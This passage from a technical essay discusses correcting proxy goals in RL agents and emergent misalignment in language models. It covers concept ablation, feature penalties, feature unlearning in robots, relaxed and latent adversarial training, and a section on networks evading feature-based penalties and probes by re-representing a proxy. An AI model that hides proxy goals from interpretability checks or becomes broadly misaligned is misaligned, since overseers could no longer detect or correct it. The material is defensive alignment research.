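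Applying SHIFT to the CoinRun agent would be harder. An inspector might reasonably keep the "end wall" feature, since walls matter for jumping. If the dictionary had merged coin and wall into one feature, ablating it would remove the goal along with the proxy. A constant preference for moving right isn't a feature, so it would never appear in the list from step 1.

### Blocking a concept while the network trains

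Researchers can also ablate the concept during training, so that the network never learns to depend on it. The evidence comes mainly from language models with *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, also makes the model behave badly on unrelated questions.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the responsible directions before any such training. Nadaf had a model read the same text twice, once described as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and took the main directions in which its activations differed. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to one another, the intervention replaces each activation vector $h$ with

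$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

on every pass through the network during fine-tuning. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data. For a proxy, the equivalent would be an agent that no longer runs to the corner and doesn't reach the cheese either. Nadaf's results all come from one model.

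Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a gentler method that penalizes a few features only when they grow. They first compare a normal model with a misaligned one to find features that changed. They keep those that can both induce misalignment in the normal model and reduce it in the misaligned one. For features that rise with misalignment, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

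where $z_k$ is a feature's strength in the model under training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its strength in a frozen copy of the original. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, this cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by only 4.14%.

The method needs a normal model as a reference. An agent trained from scratch has none, because the early network can't yet play the game. A pilot agent trained on better levels could be the reference, but a designer who had such levels could train the final agent on them.

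#### Robots that carry nothing

The closest example of a feature that nobody can randomize is "bowl grasped", from the robot controllers. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that act as if they had grasped an object when they haven't. The gripper closes on empty air, moves to the destination and opens there.

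The researchers sort recorded attempts into clean successes, failures with this error and other failures. They compare how strongly each sparse-autoencoder feature activates in each part of the image across these groups, then choose five feature-region pairs associated with the error and five associated with clean success. Further training lowers the activation of the error pairs on failed attempts and raises the activation of the success pairs on successful ones.

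In simulation, averaged over OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, the share of attempts with the error fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and clean successes rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. The robots kept about 89% of what they had previously done well. On a physical arm, clean successes rose by 20 percentage points. Training the policy just to avoid the actions recorded in its failed attempts cut OpenVLA's success rate from 26% to zero.

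Choosing features by image region mattered, since averaging over the whole image left the error rate at 45.8%. The comparison omits an obvious alternative, ordinary further training on the successful attempts. Without it, we can't tell how much the features contributed beyond the information about which attempts had succeeded.

Lee and colleagues could also use failures that the robots had already made. A mouse trained only in mazes with cheese in the corner has made no such failures, and an inspector who had recordings of them would already have levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Feature unlearning is therefore much better suited to proxies that cause visible errors but can't be randomized than to hidden proxies.

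### Describing an input that nobody can build

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary constructs an input on which the model misbehaves, and the model trains on it. This fails if the adversary can't construct the input. A standard example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of some enormous number. The adversary can describe this situation but can't construct the input, because no one can compute the factors.

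In 2019 Evan Hubinger, building on an idea of Paul Christiano's, proposed *relaxed adversarial training* for such cases. The adversary supplies a description $d$ instead of an input. An overseer who can examine the model's internals then estimates how likely it is that an input $x$ in deployment will fit the description, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if one does. The model trains to reduce the product:

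$$P\big(d(x)\big)\cdot P\big(\text{unacceptable behavior on } x \mid d(x)\big)$$

For the CoinRun agent, the description might be "the coin is behind the agent and the end wall is in view". If the overseer concluded from the network that the agent would continue to the wall, the agent would receive a penalty, even though no such level existed. In principle this fully solves the problem of the missing parameter, but it depends on the second probability, which is a prediction of behavior in a situation no one has observed. The interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested didn't improve such predictions, even for small edits to a prompt.

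*Latent adversarial training* replaces the verbal description with a change to the activations. For a layer's activations $h(x)$, training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} \mathcal{L}_\theta\big(h(x)+\delta\big)$$

The inner step finds the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $r$, that does the most damage. The outer step trains the network to give the right output despite $\delta$, without anyone having to draw an image or edit a level.

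For proxy goals, the right output in the original level may be wrong for the perturbed activations. Suppose the perturbation makes the network register a coin on the left. An agent with the intended goal should now turn left, but the correct move in the original level is right, so training would teach it to ignore coins. The method is safe only for perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. As an internal counterpart to randomizing a parameter, a designer could perturb just the proxy's direction, adding random amounts of "end wall" until that feature carried no information. This requires knowing which direction belongs to the proxy and which to the goal. It also would not correct a constant preference for moving right, which still earns full reward in every level.

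### Whether the network will hide the proxy

Many researchers object to any training on internal features, because the network may learn to represent the same thing in another way. The agent would then still pursue the proxy, but the designer could no longer see it.

A small example shows why this could happen. Let $x$ be 1 when the corner lies ahead, and let two features respond to it, $f_1 = sx$ and $f_2 = tx$. The mouse's tendency to run toward the corner is $f_1 + f_2$, and the original mazes reward any network with $s + t = 1$. The inspector knows only about $f_1$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda s^2$. The penalty is $\lambda$ for a network with $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, but zero for one with $s = 0$ and $t = 1$, even though the two behave identically. This pushes training toward the second network, where the known feature is always zero and the mouse still runs to the corner.

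Something similar probably happened in the experiments by Ustaomeroglu and Qu. When they continued fine-tuning for much longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty, and their tests were consistent with the model using other features or layers. Modifying the penalty restored only part of its effect. Nadaf saw a different kind of recovery after editing the weights of a model that had already been fine-tuned. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure formed again inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

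Evasion isn't inevitable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained language models against a probe for toxic text and found that the result depended on the training method. Probes could still detect toxicity after the models were trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Supervised fine-tuning lacked this advantage, and using several probes at once helped only marginally. The experiments couldn't show whether preference training had removed the toxic representations or only made the answers less toxic.

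The objection is also much weaker against changes to the environment. When a designer inspects a pilot, changes the levels and trains a fresh agent, no penalty on the pilot's features reaches the new network. In the example, moving the cheese reduces the reward for running to the corner, whether the tendency comes from $f_1$ or $f_2$. This is a good reason to write a parameter or search for levels first, and to intervene in the network only if both fail.

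A designer who keeps changing the levels until an inspection finds nothing still creates some pressure toward proxies that the inspection misses. Suppose inspection misses a proxy 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If half of all designs leave the agent with a proxy, about 9% of those that pass inspection will have one. If 95% of designs do, about 66% of those that pass will have one, because most clean results are then misses. A second test with the same miss rate, independent of the first and kept out of the design process, would reduce the 66% to about 16%.
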